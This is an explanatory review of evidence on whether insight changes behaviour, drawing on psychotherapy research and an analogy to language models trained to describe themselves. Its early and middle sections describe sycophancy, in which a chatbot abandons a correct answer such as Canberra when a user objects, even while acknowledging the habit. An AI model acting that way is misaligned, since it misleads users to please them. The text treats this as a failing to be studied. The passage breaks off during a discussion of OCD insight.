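# Does insight change behaviour? Evidence from psychotherapy and from language models trained to describe themselves

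## What would it mean for insight to change behaviour?

In psychotherapy, insight is a patient's understanding of their recurring patterns, where these come from and how they relate to symptoms. Many therapies, especially those descended from psychoanalysis, try to increase insight, on the theory that patients who understand a pattern are better able to change it. Similarly, some developers of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) train a model to describe its flaws, tendencies or values in the hope that it will then act differently.

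People can explain a habit well and still keep it, which is a problem for both theories. Suppose a woman knows why she avoids conflict with her husband. Arguments in her childhood home ended with her father leaving for days, so she learned to smooth things over before they started. She now shrugs off every disagreement, even when she notices herself doing it. *No Change?* (De Smet, Meganck and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with real patients in much the same position, nineteen people in Belgium whose depression scores had not reliably changed after therapy. Fifteen of them described gains in insight. One said, "Rationally I know what my problems are or what I should do", and added that nothing was changing. The researchers chose these patients because they had not improved, so the interviews show that insight can fail to bring relief, but not how often it fails.

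Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The user replies that it must be Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. When someone asks whether it tends to give in to pushback, it says yes, and then it gives in to the next user who objects. Researchers call this habit of giving in sycophancy. One common measure, used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), is how often a model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects.

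The chatbot is also invented, and it is less typical than the woman, because models mostly deny that they would cave when someone asks them directly (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026, *Strangers to Themselves*). The nearest real case is *Introspective Coupling* (2026), in which Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to state whether they would have answered differently without a user's hint. The training also penalised any departure from the original behaviour, so any remaining sycophancy was partly by design. However, a gap between knowing and doing does appear in *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, where giving models self-knowledge alone did not reduce their failures.

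### What counts as insight

The definition above follows Jennissen, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, who include links between past and present experience, typical relationship patterns, and how trouble with other people contributes to emotions and symptoms. Grosse Holtforth, Boswell and colleagues (2007), in *Insight in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*, define insight more broadly, as any new understanding of oneself or others in which the person makes a new connection and can put it into words. They distinguish this from awareness. The woman who notices her throat tighten when her husband raises his voice is aware of a reaction, but she gains insight only when she connects the tightness with her father's departures.

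Therapists have long suspected that some insights don't change behaviour. In 1963, Albert Ellis, an early cognitive therapist, distinguished intellectual from emotional insight (quoted in Grosse Holtforth and colleagues). In both, patients see that a belief is wrong or a behaviour is self-defeating, and want to change it. Intellectual insight stops there, and Ellis compared it to "an idle New Year's resolution". Emotional insight has more force and commitment, and involves "thinking and acting; wishing and practicing".

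Read strictly, that definition makes it impossible for a study to find emotional insight without changed behaviour, because an insight counts as emotional only once the patient has begun to act on it. A more useful definition distinguishes emotional from intellectual insight by what the patient feels. The psychologist John Teasdale, for instance, contrasted agreement with a specific proposition ("knowing with the head") with a broader sense of a situation that is tied directly to emotion and is hard to put into words. A researcher can then rate how strongly a patient felt something during a session and look separately at what the patient did in the following months. Grosse Holtforth and colleagues predict that insights with strong feeling will have larger and longer-lasting effects, but they think mostly intellectual ones can help too.

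Psychiatrists also use "insight" in a narrower sense, best called illness insight, to mean recognising that one is ill or that one's beliefs are unreasonable. *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* summarises an influential 1990 account that divides it into three parts: recognising that one has a mental disorder, attributing one's symptoms to it, and accepting the need for treatment. A person can easily have one kind of insight without the other. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder may know that his hands are clean but not why he began to wash them forty times a day. The woman who avoids conflict may have no illness to recognise.

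Both kinds of insight face the objection that they are merely agreement. *Insight in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports some patients' complaint that illness insight merely amounts to accepting the doctor's opinion. Albert Bandura, a leading behavioural psychologist, raised the same objection to insight in therapy. He called it "social conversion", in which the client learns to adopt the therapist's point of view, and feared that pursuing it might be unethical.

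### Why analysts expected insight to cure, and behaviour therapists did not

The expectation that insight would change behaviour began with Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who proposed in 1895 that neurotic symptoms would disappear if patients became aware of memories they had repressed. The first analysts reasoned that if not knowing caused a symptom, telling the patient should remove it. In *On Beginning the Treatment*, Freud (1913) recalled that when they learned of a forgotten childhood trauma from a parent or a nurse, they hurried to tell the patient, certain that the neurosis would soon end. The result was "a severe disappointment". Each time Freud told one girl her mother's account of a forgotten episode, she had a hysterical attack and then forgot it again.

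Freud kept the goal but changed his account of how to reach it. He now thought that forces he called resistances had pushed the memory out of mind, and that conscious knowledge was powerless until treatment overcame them. He compared the patient's new knowledge to a decree from the Ministry of Justice, which changes nothing until the local magistrates hear of it and are willing to obey. He thought the energy to overcome resistance had to come from the transference, the feelings a patient carries over from earlier relationships onto the analyst. Information only showed the patient where to direct that energy. So by 1913 the founder of insight therapy had concluded that telling patients the truth about themselves is not enough, although he still thought it set a useful process in motion.

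Later analysts focused less on buried memories and more on the models of self and other that people form in early relationships, as *Current Perspective on the Therapeutic Preset for Substance-Assisted Psychotherapy* describes. Jennissen and colleagues suggest that understanding these models might weaken them because it increases a patient's sense of control and lets the patient look for other ways to behave. For example, a woman who sees that she has been treating her husband as if he were her father can try responding to him differently.

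Behaviour therapists thought they could treat the woman's fear without tracing it to her father. Their approach grew out of learning theory, as *Cognitive Behavior Therapy at the Crossroads* recounts. In that theory, a fear is a learned association that new learning can weaken. In Joseph Wolpe's systematic desensitisation, a patient relaxes while imagining feared situations, starting with the mildest, until they no longer cause alarm. The woman might start by imagining a disagreement about what to have for dinner, then work up to harder ones.

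Doubts about whether the older therapies worked also strengthened the movement. *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* singles out an article by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, *The Effects of Psychotherapy*, which argued that neurotic patients fared as well without therapy as with it. This hurt the analysts' case, but it doesn't settle whether insight changes behaviour, since a therapy can fail either because insight does nothing or because the therapy never produced much insight.

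In 1965, Joseph Cautela reported that some of his patients made insightful remarks ("Oh, I see it!") as desensitisation took effect, though their therapist had not tried to explain where the symptoms came from. He considered the remarks by-products of improvement. His cases show that insight can occur without anyone trying to produce it, but they can't show that it never contributes to improvement.

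The two camps have since moved closer together. In the late 1960s, behaviour therapists began to treat beliefs as causes of behaviour. This led to cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to notice and replace inaccurate thoughts. Grosse Holtforth and colleagues argue that most CBT therapists now deliberately promote insight, even if they call it something else.

### Four ways insight and change could be related

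The same authors retell a case that shows how hard it is to infer cause from a sequence of events. A student came to therapy because he froze in exams. While they were preparing for desensitisation, the therapist picked up on a negative remark about the student's wife, and later suggested that the freezing was displaced anger at her. The student realised that he resented her control over him. Afterwards he did well in his exams and began to confront her.

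The insight may have caused the change. Or the change may have caused the insight, if his fear had already begun to ease and being calmer allowed him to look at his marriage. A third factor, such as growing trust in the therapist, could have made him both more candid and less anxious. Or the two may be unrelated, and he changed because he had studied harder that term. At least in their pure forms, these explanations lead to different predictions.

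| Relation | Correlation across patients | Timing | Randomised experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight causes change | Positive | Insight rises first | Raising insight improves behaviour |
| Change causes insight | Positive | Behaviour improves first | Improving behaviour raises insight; raising insight does not improve behaviour |
| A third factor causes both | Positive, but absent among patients who are alike on that factor | Either may come first | Raising the factor moves both; raising insight alone does not improve behaviour |
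| Neither affects the other, and no third factor links them | About zero | No regular order | Raising one leaves the other where it was |

Correlation is the weakest of these tests, because three of the four relations predict one. Jennissen and colleagues found a moderate correlation between insight and outcome across studies, which counts against the last row but does little to distinguish the other three. Timing is a better test. If behaviour changes before insight does, that counts against the claim that insight causes the change, since a cause must come before its effect (the requirement of temporal precedence). Finding that insight changes first wouldn't prove the claim, because a third factor might affect insight first and behaviour later.

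Randomised experiments are the strongest test, but they are hard to design because researchers cannot give patients insight directly. A trial can assign some patients to a therapy that works on insight and others to the same therapy without that component, but the component may also alter the patients' hopes or their bond with the therapist. Researchers therefore also test whether insight was the mediator, the variable through which the treatment had its effect. Insight and behaviour can also affect each other in turn. A little insight may prompt an honest conversation, and if it goes better than the patient feared, the patient may learn something more from it.

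An experimenter can copy a language model exactly, train one copy to describe itself, leave the other alone and compare the two. But because of how models learn, the experimenter can't change the self-description without changing other things too.

### How a language model learns to describe itself

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the model make these predictions across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including text about how AI assistants behave.

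Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the answers that developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many researchers blame this stage for sycophancy, arguing that a model trained on human approval learns to please people. Others find signs of sycophancy already in pretraining, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to how researchers measure it. A model may change its answer under pressure because it gives the user's view a lot of weight, or because it had low confidence in its first answer.

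Later experiments use two more techniques. Synthetic document training fine-tunes a model on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents, such as news stories or forum posts, instead of on conversations. For example, a developer might generate thousands of articles that mention that a certain model stands by correct answers. The articles present this claim as a fact about the world, and the training never includes it as a reply. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. They can remove it afterwards, so they can easily compare the model with and without the new training.

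A model's self-report is any text it generates about its own behaviour, traits or values. The model produces it by predicting the next word, as it does with all text, and nothing in that process requires it to consult a record of what it has done. "I sometimes give in when users push back" might reflect the model's own habits, or it might repeat what people have written about chatbots. A self-report therefore counts as self-knowledge only if it is accurate about this particular model, and not only about models in general. Blandfort and Pawar test for this by prompting a model to predict its own behaviour and then putting the same question to it about "capable AI agents in general". If the general answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, the model has shown no special knowledge of itself. The same check would be worth applying to people, since an explanation such as "I avoid conflict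 because of my parents" could be true of many of them.

Three kinds of training can be described as teaching a model about itself, but they have different goals. The first trains a model to report its existing behaviour accurately. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's response to a prompt, extracted a property of the response (such as its second character), and fine-tuned the model to give that property when asked what it would do. They used 30,000 such examples. Applied to the caving chatbot, this method would teach it to say that it caves, and the training would have worked even if it kept caving. Any change in its behaviour would be an unintended effect, known as behavioural drift, and would make its description of itself out of date. Drift happens because the same weights produce both the report and the behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar saw it in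 models they fine-tuned in a similar way.

A developer who trains a chatbot on a new self-description starts with a statement that is not yet true. The developer teaches the chatbot that it holds firm under pressure and hopes that its answers will come to match. In therapy this would be closer to suggestion than to insight, and Bandura's worry about conversion fully applies. One obvious failure would be a chatbot that says it holds firm but gives in at the next objection.

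The remaining kind teaches values together with the reasons for them. The training texts might explain that someone about to take the wrong dose of a medicine most needs a correct answer when they are sure of a wrong one, and that agreeing with them would not be kind. The texts don't have to describe what the model currently does. Developers who use this method hope the model will apply the reasons to cases that no example covered, so they should be tested in a new situation, such as one where a user never disputes a fact but keeps pressing for praise of a bad business plan.

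## Do patients who gain more insight improve more?

Patients who gain more insight improve more on average, but the link is moderate and varies widely between studies. The best estimate comes from the first meta-analysis of the question, published by Jennissen and colleagues in 2018, which pooled the results of earlier studies and gave more weight to the more precise ones.

The researchers searched four databases for work in English or German, checked reference lists and asked experts about missing studies. They found 13,849 records, read 261 publications in full and kept 22 studies, with 1,112 patients. One study reported separate results for two therapies, so the analysis contains 23 correlations. Eligible studies followed adults who were seeking help for a psychological problem and saw a trained therapist. The studies also had to measure patients' insight quantitatively during therapy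 or at the end of it, and measure the outcome at the same time or later.

The pooled correlation was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.40. Individual results ranged from −0.08 to 0.68, and 11 of the 23 were not statistically significant. Small samples make these nonsignificant results weaker evidence against a correlation. Sixteen of the samples had fewer than fifty patients, and a study of thirty patients would detect a true correlation of 0.31 only about four times in ten.

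Jennissen and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than the effect of small samples. By their figures, roughly two-thirds of the true correlations would lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so insight and improvement may be only weakly related in some settings.

A pooled figure can also be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Jennissen and colleagues found little sign of this. One of their checks estimates which studies are missing and adds them back. It added two, and the correlation rose slightly, to 0.35. However, such checks can easily miss a problem when there are only 23 results.

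### How strong is a correlation of 0.31?

Squaring the correlation between insight and outcome gives the share of variation in outcome that goes with variation in insight, which here is about 10%. The other 90% goes with other things, such as how ill patients were at the start, what happened in their lives during treatment, and measurement error. The Carlat Report's *Insight in therapy still relevant after all these years* compares the correlation to the one between age and blood pressure. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure, but age is a poor guide to any one person's reading.

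Among 200 patients, half of whom improve, a correlation of 0.31 would mean that about 65 of the 100 patients with higher insight improve, against 35 of the 100 with lower insight. This comparison probably makes the link look a little stronger than it is, because it treats insight and improvement as things a patient either has or lacks. If both vary by degrees, with most patients near the middle, splitting the patients at the midpoint of each gives something closer to 60 against 40.

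Either way, at least a third of the patients with higher insight do not improve. They may resemble the unimproved patients De Smet and colleagues interviewed, eight of whom said they had learned why they had their difficulties.

Most of these studies did not measure behaviour. Twelve of the 22 measured symptoms, and only three measured how patients got on with other people. The woman who avoids conflict with her husband could count as improved because she became less depressed, even if she still gave way in every disagreement. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about whether patients who gain more insight feel better than about whether they act differently.

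Jennissen and colleagues compare their result with the one for the therapeutic alliance, which is the quality of the collaboration between patient and therapist, including their bond and their agreement on goals. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome, or about 8% of the variance.

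The two correlations are too close to show that insight is the better predictor, but the alliance figure is much more reliable because it is based on more than 25 times as many patients. The two percentages can't simply be added to say that insight and alliance account for 18% of the differences in outcome, because they may overlap. Patients who trust their therapist may talk more openly and understand more as a result.

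### How researchers score insight

The 22 studies used 18 different measures of insight. Patients rated their own insight in six studies, and clinicians rated it in the other 16. The clinician was sometimes the patient's own therapist and sometimes an independent judge.

*The Reliability and Validity of a Measure of Self-Understanding of Interpersonal Patterns* (Connolly, Crits-Christoph and colleagues, 1999) presents one of the self-report scales. It lists 19 patterns, each combining a wish, another person's response and the patient's reaction. Patients mark the patterns that are a problem for them, then rate each from 1 (only recognising it) to 4 (understanding its history). Suppose the woman marks three patterns and rates them 1, 2 and 4. Her recognition score is 3, the number of patterns she marked, and her self-understanding score is about 2.3, the average of her ratings. That self-understanding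 score would be ordinary, since averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.5 in people with depression, cocaine dependence or generalised anxiety, and undergraduates scored about the same.

*SUIP-R Scale* (Connolly, 1997) breaks understanding into smaller steps. One item describes needing to keep someone close and being willing to do whatever it takes to stop them leaving. At the start of therapy, a patient might say only that she does this with one person. Later she might add that she does it with several people and that past relationships are the reason. She might also say that she is partly responsible for the pattern continuing and that she can catch herself doing it. The last option is that she can consider another view of the situation at that moment.

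At that point the scale no longer measures insight alone. Someone who can stop in the middle of an argument and see it differently has already begun to change, so any correlation between high scores and improvement is partly due to the scores measuring improvement themselves. Another weakness is that the option about past relationships gets the same score whether a patient chooses it because the explanation is true or because her therapist believes it.

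Self-ratings also depend on the ability they are meant to measure, since patients with little insight may not notice that they lack it. *The Development of a Comprehensive Coding System for Evaluating Insight* (Yaffe-Herbst, Joffe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which raters instead score a clinical interview about the same kinds of pattern.

Outside raters also help because if one person scores both insight and outcome, that person's general impression can affect both scores. A therapist who is pleased with a case may credit the patient with understanding more and getting better. Measuring both at the same time can cause a similar problem. A patient who leaves a session in a good mood may report that she learned a lot and feels less distressed, but believe neither by the following week. If mood that day accounted for 31% of the variation in each score, and the scores had nothing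 else in common, they would still correlate at 0.31.

Some of the studies are open to this objection. Five of the 23 correlations compare insight with the outcome of the same session, and in two of these, both scores came from a single questionnaire. Jennissen and colleagues judged study quality partly by whether different people rated insight and outcome, and whether they did so in different sessions. In about half of the studies, they found a notable risk of distortion from shared raters, shared timing, patients dropping out or similar problems. None of the studies reported keeping insight raters unaware of information that might sway them.

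Research on the alliance gives some idea of how much timing can matter. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation with outcome of 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end, close to the final measurement of outcome. Random scoring errors, by contrast, make a correlation look weaker than it is. The true link between insight and improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than 0.31, but shared raters and shared timing are good reasons not to assume that it is larger.

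### What other reviews found

In an earlier review, Paserpskytė was more doubtful. *Investigation into whether Insight Acquired in Psychotherapy is Associated with Treatment Outcome*, a University of Sheffield thesis, examined 20 studies published up to January 2012 and found "only tentative evidence" that insight plays a part in outcome. Several studies found no link, including two that followed patients from session to session. Only seven of the 20 used independent raters, and half relied on a single point of view, usually the patient's or the therapist's.

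Nine of those 20 studies are also among the 22 that Jennissen and colleagues pooled, so the two reviews disagree partly because of their methods. Paserpskytė weighed the studies one by one, which makes a set of small studies with many non-significant results look inconsistent even if most of them point in the same direction. Pooling shows the common direction but can hide how much the studies differ. Some of the 20 did not test the link directly. They compared an insight-oriented therapy with other treatments, and such a therapy can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to insight.

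Whether patients who gain more insight improve more may depend on what counts as improvement. In one of the shared studies, Høglend and colleagues followed 43 patients after psychodynamic therapy, the family of treatments descended from psychoanalysis. Paserpskytė reports that patients' insight two years after therapy predicted how much their relationships and self-esteem had changed at four years, but not how much their symptoms had changed. If this pattern held more widely, which one study this small can't establish, studies that measure only symptoms would understate the improvement associated with insight.

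Nobody seems to have pooled the correlation again since 2018. A more recent narrative review, *Becoming Aware Through Internal Exploration*, describes the evidence linking awareness to better outcomes as consistent. It supports this by listing favourable studies, which is a weaker method than pooling every study that meets fixed criteria.

Clients often mention insight. INPSY's *Giant meta-analysis of 177 studies* describes a synthesis of research that asked clients what therapy had changed for them, and deeper self-knowledge was among the answers. This is a good reason to think people want insight from therapy for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether the clients who gained the most insight also improved the most.

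### Is the link specific to psychodynamic therapy?

The highest correlation in the meta-analysis, 0.68, came from general counselling, even though psychodynamic therapists aim at insight more directly than most others. Correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 in psychodynamic treatments and from −0.08 to 0.34 in CBT. An earlier overview that Jennissen and colleagues cite had suggested that the link might be found only in psychodynamic treatments.

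The CBT range looks lower, but it rests on four samples totalling 176 patients. Jennissen and colleagues calculated that their comparison of therapy types had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. Their tests of whether the link depends on the patient's diagnosis or on who rates the insight also had too little statistical power.

Individual studies have mixed results. Connolly Gibbons and colleagues combined data from 184 patients in several kinds of therapy, and according to Paserpskytė, gains in self-understanding went with improvement in every kind. But in a trial by Kallestad and colleagues, insight rose in psychodynamic therapy and not in cognitive therapy. If CBT produces little insight of this kind, its patients will differ less in how much they gain, and any link with outcome will be harder to see. Patients can improve without gaining much insight. Connolly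 and colleagues found that psychodynamic therapy raised self-understanding more than medication did, while symptoms improved by similar amounts.

If insight and improvement were linked only in psychodynamic therapy, that would fit the theory that insight is what makes that therapy work. It would also fit Bandura's suspicion that insight is a conversion to the therapist's views, because patients who are doing well might be readier to adopt their therapist's explanations. A link in CBT as well would count against the idea that insight matters only when a therapist sets out to produce it. Insight might then help patients in any therapy, or it might just tend to appear when therapy of any kind is going well. Neither result would show whether insight causes improvement.

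### Why three explanations fit the same correlation

In *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy*, an editorial on the meta-analysis, Høglend (2018) warned that insight may be a result of improvement or a stand-in for some other process. He had no obvious reason to play down insight, since his group had reported that a technique focused on the relationship between patient and therapist increased insight and then improved outcomes.

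The 200 imagined patients would divide the same way if improvement had led to insight. Jennissen and colleagues point out that patients whose symptoms have eased may find it easier to think openly about themselves. There is some evidence against the simple version of this idea, in which distress makes it harder for patients to understand themselves. Connolly and colleagues measured three groups of patients before treatment and found almost no correlation between their self-understanding scores and the severity of their symptoms. Relief could still lead to insight in other ways, for instance by giving a patient the confidence to try a difficult conversation and learn from how it went.

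Most of the studies can't separate these two explanations. Nine of the 23 correlations compare the change in insight with the change in outcome. This is better than comparing levels because it shows that the patients who gained more insight also improved more. But if both rose between the first and last sessions, the correlation doesn't show which rose first. Only three of the 23 compare insight with an outcome measured afterwards.

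A third factor could also produce the whole correlation if it correlated at about 0.56 with both insight and improvement. The alliance, as researchers currently measure it, is too weakly related to outcome to produce it alone. Even if the alliance correlated at 0.5 with insight, it would account for a correlation of only about 0.14. Jennissen and colleagues suggest another candidate, the quality of a patient's inner models of self and others, which might improve during therapy and bring both insight and relief.

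The pooled data from Connolly Gibbons and colleagues show how hard it is to test for such a factor. After the researchers adjusted for gains in coping skills and self-image, self-understanding no longer predicted improvement. Those gains may have caused the improvement, with insight only accompanying them. But insight may also have helped patients to cope better and think better of themselves, in which case the adjustment removed the effect the researchers were looking for.

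Insight and improvement could still be unrelated only if shared raters and passing moods produced the entire correlation of 0.31.

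## Does insight come before improvement or after it?

Most studies that looked at timing in psychodynamic therapy found that insight improved before symptoms did. However, these studies are small, and some did not test whether symptom relief also leads to insight. Illness insight, by contrast, tends to improve along with symptoms, and in one treatment it rose after patients had changed their behaviour.

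### How repeated measurement tests the order

To find out whether insight or symptoms changed first, researchers measure both at many sessions and test whether insight at one session predicts symptoms at the next, and vice versa. Each test has to adjust for the patient's earlier level of whatever is being predicted, because someone who feels well this week will probably feel well next week, regardless of what she has understood in between.

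Insight can come both before and after improvement. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), a meta-analysis of individual patient data, found a two-way relationship early in therapy between symptoms and the patient's alliance with the therapist. When the alliance improved, symptoms later fell, and when symptoms fell, the alliance later improved. Insight and symptom relief could reinforce each other in the same way.

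Researchers also have to separate changes within a patient from differences between patients. The example below shows why, using invented scores from 0 to 10 for insight and distress in two patients: the woman who avoids conflict and a man who loses his temper at work.

| Invented scores | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's insight | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
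| Woman's distress | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Man's insight | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Man's distress | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Within each patient, insight rises by two points and distress falls by two points one session later. Comparing only the patients' averages makes insight look harmful, because the woman has much more of it than the man and is twice as distressed. This may be because she has been unhappy for years and has spent much of that time wondering why.

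To isolate the second pattern, researchers can subtract each patient's average from that patient's scores. The woman's insight scores become −1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, and the man's become −1, −1, +1 and +1. This removes the gap between the two patients and the influence of anything that stayed the same throughout therapy, such as upbringing. Researchers can then test whether distress falls after sessions in which a patient's insight is above that patient's average. If the woman's distress had fallen at session 2 and her insight had risen at session 3, the results would have suggested that relief came first.

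Real data can show the same reversal. Rubel, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Patients' in-session experiences and symptom change*, studied 1,550 patients in CBT at a German outpatient clinic. Patients rated their distress before each session and described their experience of it afterwards. When patients were more emotionally involved in a session than was usual for them, their symptoms tended to improve by the next one. Yet patients who were more involved overall had worse symptoms than other patients. Someone who only compared patients with one another might have advised therapists to discourage emotional involvement.

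### Evidence from psychodynamic therapy

*Insight and symptom reduction in time-limited psychoanalytic counseling* (Kivlighan, Multon and Patton, 2000) followed 12 clients through 20 sessions. Before each session, clients rated how much their main complaints troubled them. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire about its important events, and three judges scored the answers for insight. Increases in insight came before reductions in the complaints.

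In this design, different people rated insight and distress, and they did so at different times, which avoids two problems that affect many of the studies behind the pooled correlation. But over the 20 sessions insight rose steadily and distress fell, and any two things with steady trends will appear to predict each other. For example, a child's height this month predicts her vocabulary next month because both increase with age. Only the smaller ups and downs around the trends can show which came first, and here they come from just twelve people.

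Jennissen, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues (2021), in *Insight as a mechanism of change in dynamic therapy*, studied 100 patients with major depression from a trial that randomly assigned patients to psychodynamic or cognitive therapy at a community clinic in Pennsylvania. Graduate students rated insight from recordings of the first session, a session shortly before month 2 and one near the end of therapy. Nobody told the students which therapy they were hearing, although they could have guessed. Trained evaluators rated depression at the start, at month 2 and at month 5.

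In psychodynamic therapy, patients who had gained more insight by month 2 improved more between months 2 and 5. The correlation, adjusted for other factors, was −0.21 (p = 0.035); the minus sign means that more insight went with a larger fall in depression. The average patient in this group gained 0.22 points on a five-point insight scale. The researchers estimated that a gain of that size predicted a further fall of about 1.2 points in depression, compared with an average fall of 3 points over those months. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.4 points.

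The researchers had also expected insight and depression to change at the same time, but found no sign that they did. They suggest that insight takes time to work, because patients first have to act on it and get better responses from other people.

In cognitive therapy, early gains in insight did not predict later improvement (a correlation of −0.02). The difference between cognitive and psychodynamic therapy was not statistically significant, so this result does not show that insight matters only in psychodynamic therapy. Timing may also have contributed to the difference. Patients in cognitive therapy made about 80% of their average improvement by month 2, which left little later improvement to predict. In psychodynamic therapy, about 65% of the improvement came after month 2.

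There are other reasons for caution. The link was not quite significant across the two therapies combined. The trial randomised 237 patients, but this analysis left out 137 of them, mostly because they had dropped out early or missed assessments. The analysis adjusted for how depressed patients were at the start, but not at month 2. If the patients who gained insight early were still more depressed than the others at that point, they may have improved more afterwards because they had more room to improve. The researchers also did not test whether early relief led to later insight, and they note that statistical models that estimate effects in both directions need larger samples.

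Jennissen and colleagues list eight earlier studies that related changes in insight to later changes in outcome. Six found a significant link in at least one type of therapy, and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.59. One of the six was a trial by Kallestad and colleagues of 49 patients with personality disorders marked by anxiety. Insight gained between sessions 6 and 36 of psychodynamic therapy predicted improvement over two years in both symptoms and how patients got on with other people. The result on relationships is closer to a test of changed behaviour than most studies of insight provide.

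But the count of eight may be too high. *Insight as a Dual-Perspective Construct* (Front, Yaffe-Herbst and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these studies as measuring the change in insight from the start of therapy to the end. If that is right, the changes in insight and symptoms overlapped, and the study can't show which came first.

The study by Front and colleagues has the same limitation. It began with 393 patients at an Israeli university counselling centre, but only 36 had the follow-up interview needed to measure a change in insight. Patients and clinicians each answered a single question about how well the patient understood themselves. When they agreed on how much insight a patient had gained, improvement did not rise steadily with insight. Patients who gained a lot of insight improved more, but patients who gained almost none also did well. Those who started with more insight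 tended to improve less, perhaps because their symptoms also tended to be milder at the start, leaving less room to improve.

Insight may come before relief in only some patients. According to *The anger depression mechanism in dynamic therapy*, patients who expressed more anger in one session were less depressed at the next. Higher insight, as rated by observers, accounted for this link among patients with few personality problems, while a better alliance with the therapist accounted for it among those with more.

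*Effectiveness and mechanisms of Intensive Short-Term Dynamic Psychotherapy for treatment-resistant depression* reanalysed a trial of psychodynamic therapy with 86 patients. Depression, emotional repression and negative feelings all eased considerably, but none of them clearly changed first. The trial did not measure insight. Its results cover the end of treatment and a follow-up three months later, so a process that changed a week or two before depression would seem to change at the same time.

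### Sudden gains in cognitive therapy

Some patients' symptoms fall sharply between one therapy session and the next and stay lower, which researchers call a sudden gain. In 1999, Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis reported sudden gains in more than a third of the patients they studied in cognitive therapy for depression. Raters who scored session recordings found more changes in patients' thinking in the session just before each gain than in comparison sessions. Tang and DeRubeis proposed that the new way of thinking triggered the gain, which then strengthened the alliance between patient and therapist and led to further changes in thinking.

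For example, a man might arrive at a therapy session convinced that a friend is ignoring him because she dislikes him. During the session he realises he has no evidence for this, and a week later he is much less depressed. His realisation is an insight in the broad sense that Grosse Holtforth and colleagues use, but he may still not know that he expects rejection from everyone, or why.

This evidence favours the view that changes in thinking come first, but the raters worked backwards from sudden gains, so the method can't show how often patients changed their thinking just as much and then felt no better. The apparent order could also be a product of the measurements, because depression questionnaires usually cover the past week or two. A man whose mood began to lift the day before a session would still report a bad week, but he might think more flexibly once the session began. His score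 wouldn't fall until the following week, so the change in thinking would seem to have come first.

Researchers have been slow to settle these questions. More than twenty years after the original study, Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* that sudden gains were well established as common and clinically important, but that relatively few researchers had tried to identify what leads to them.

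A broader objection is that much of the improvement in therapy comes too early for insight to explain. *Examining childhood experiences and personality functioning as potential predictors* tracked symptoms in patients with anxiety disorders. Their average symptom score fell by 0.28 between the measurement before therapy and the first one during it, and by 0.59 over the whole of therapy. The two figures come from somewhat different groups of patients, but they suggest that nearly half of the improvement came before therapists had much chance to change how patients thought. Starting therapy may give people hope. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have felt better soon anyway. Insight gained in therapy can't have caused this early improvement, although it could still contribute to later improvement.

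Cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) provides more direct evidence that changes in thinking come first. *Changes in cognitive processes and coping strategies precede changes in symptoms* measured patients' thinking, coping and symptoms repeatedly during treatment, and found that thinking and coping changed before symptoms did. Patients who began with worse symptoms also began with worse scores on every other measure, and such lasting differences between patients can be mistaken for an effect of change. However, not all of these measures concern understanding. For example, a patient's symptoms may ease because she stops avoiding the street where she was attacked, which is a change in behaviour.

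### Illness insight and recovery

The timing looks different for illness insight, the recognition that one is ill or that one's beliefs are unreasonable. *Changes in insight throughout the natural four-year course of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Wolf, du Mortier and colleagues, 2023) studied 253 people, with interviews at the start, after two years and after four. About two-thirds of them saw a mental health professional during each two-year period, but the researchers did not assign any treatment.

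At each interview, people with poorer insight had more severe OCD, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.45. Within the same person over time, the correlation was only 0.19. Much of the link therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between people. Scoring errors may also explain some of the drop, because they obscure small changes more than large differences.

People whose insight improved in the first two years tended to have milder OCD at four years, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Even a significant result would not have shown whether insight improved before symptoms, because the analysis adjusted for severity at the start but not at two years. Insight and symptoms could have improved together in the first two years and then stayed improved. So the study suggests that insight and symptoms change at about the same time, but it is too imprecise to rule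 out a modest effect of early insight.

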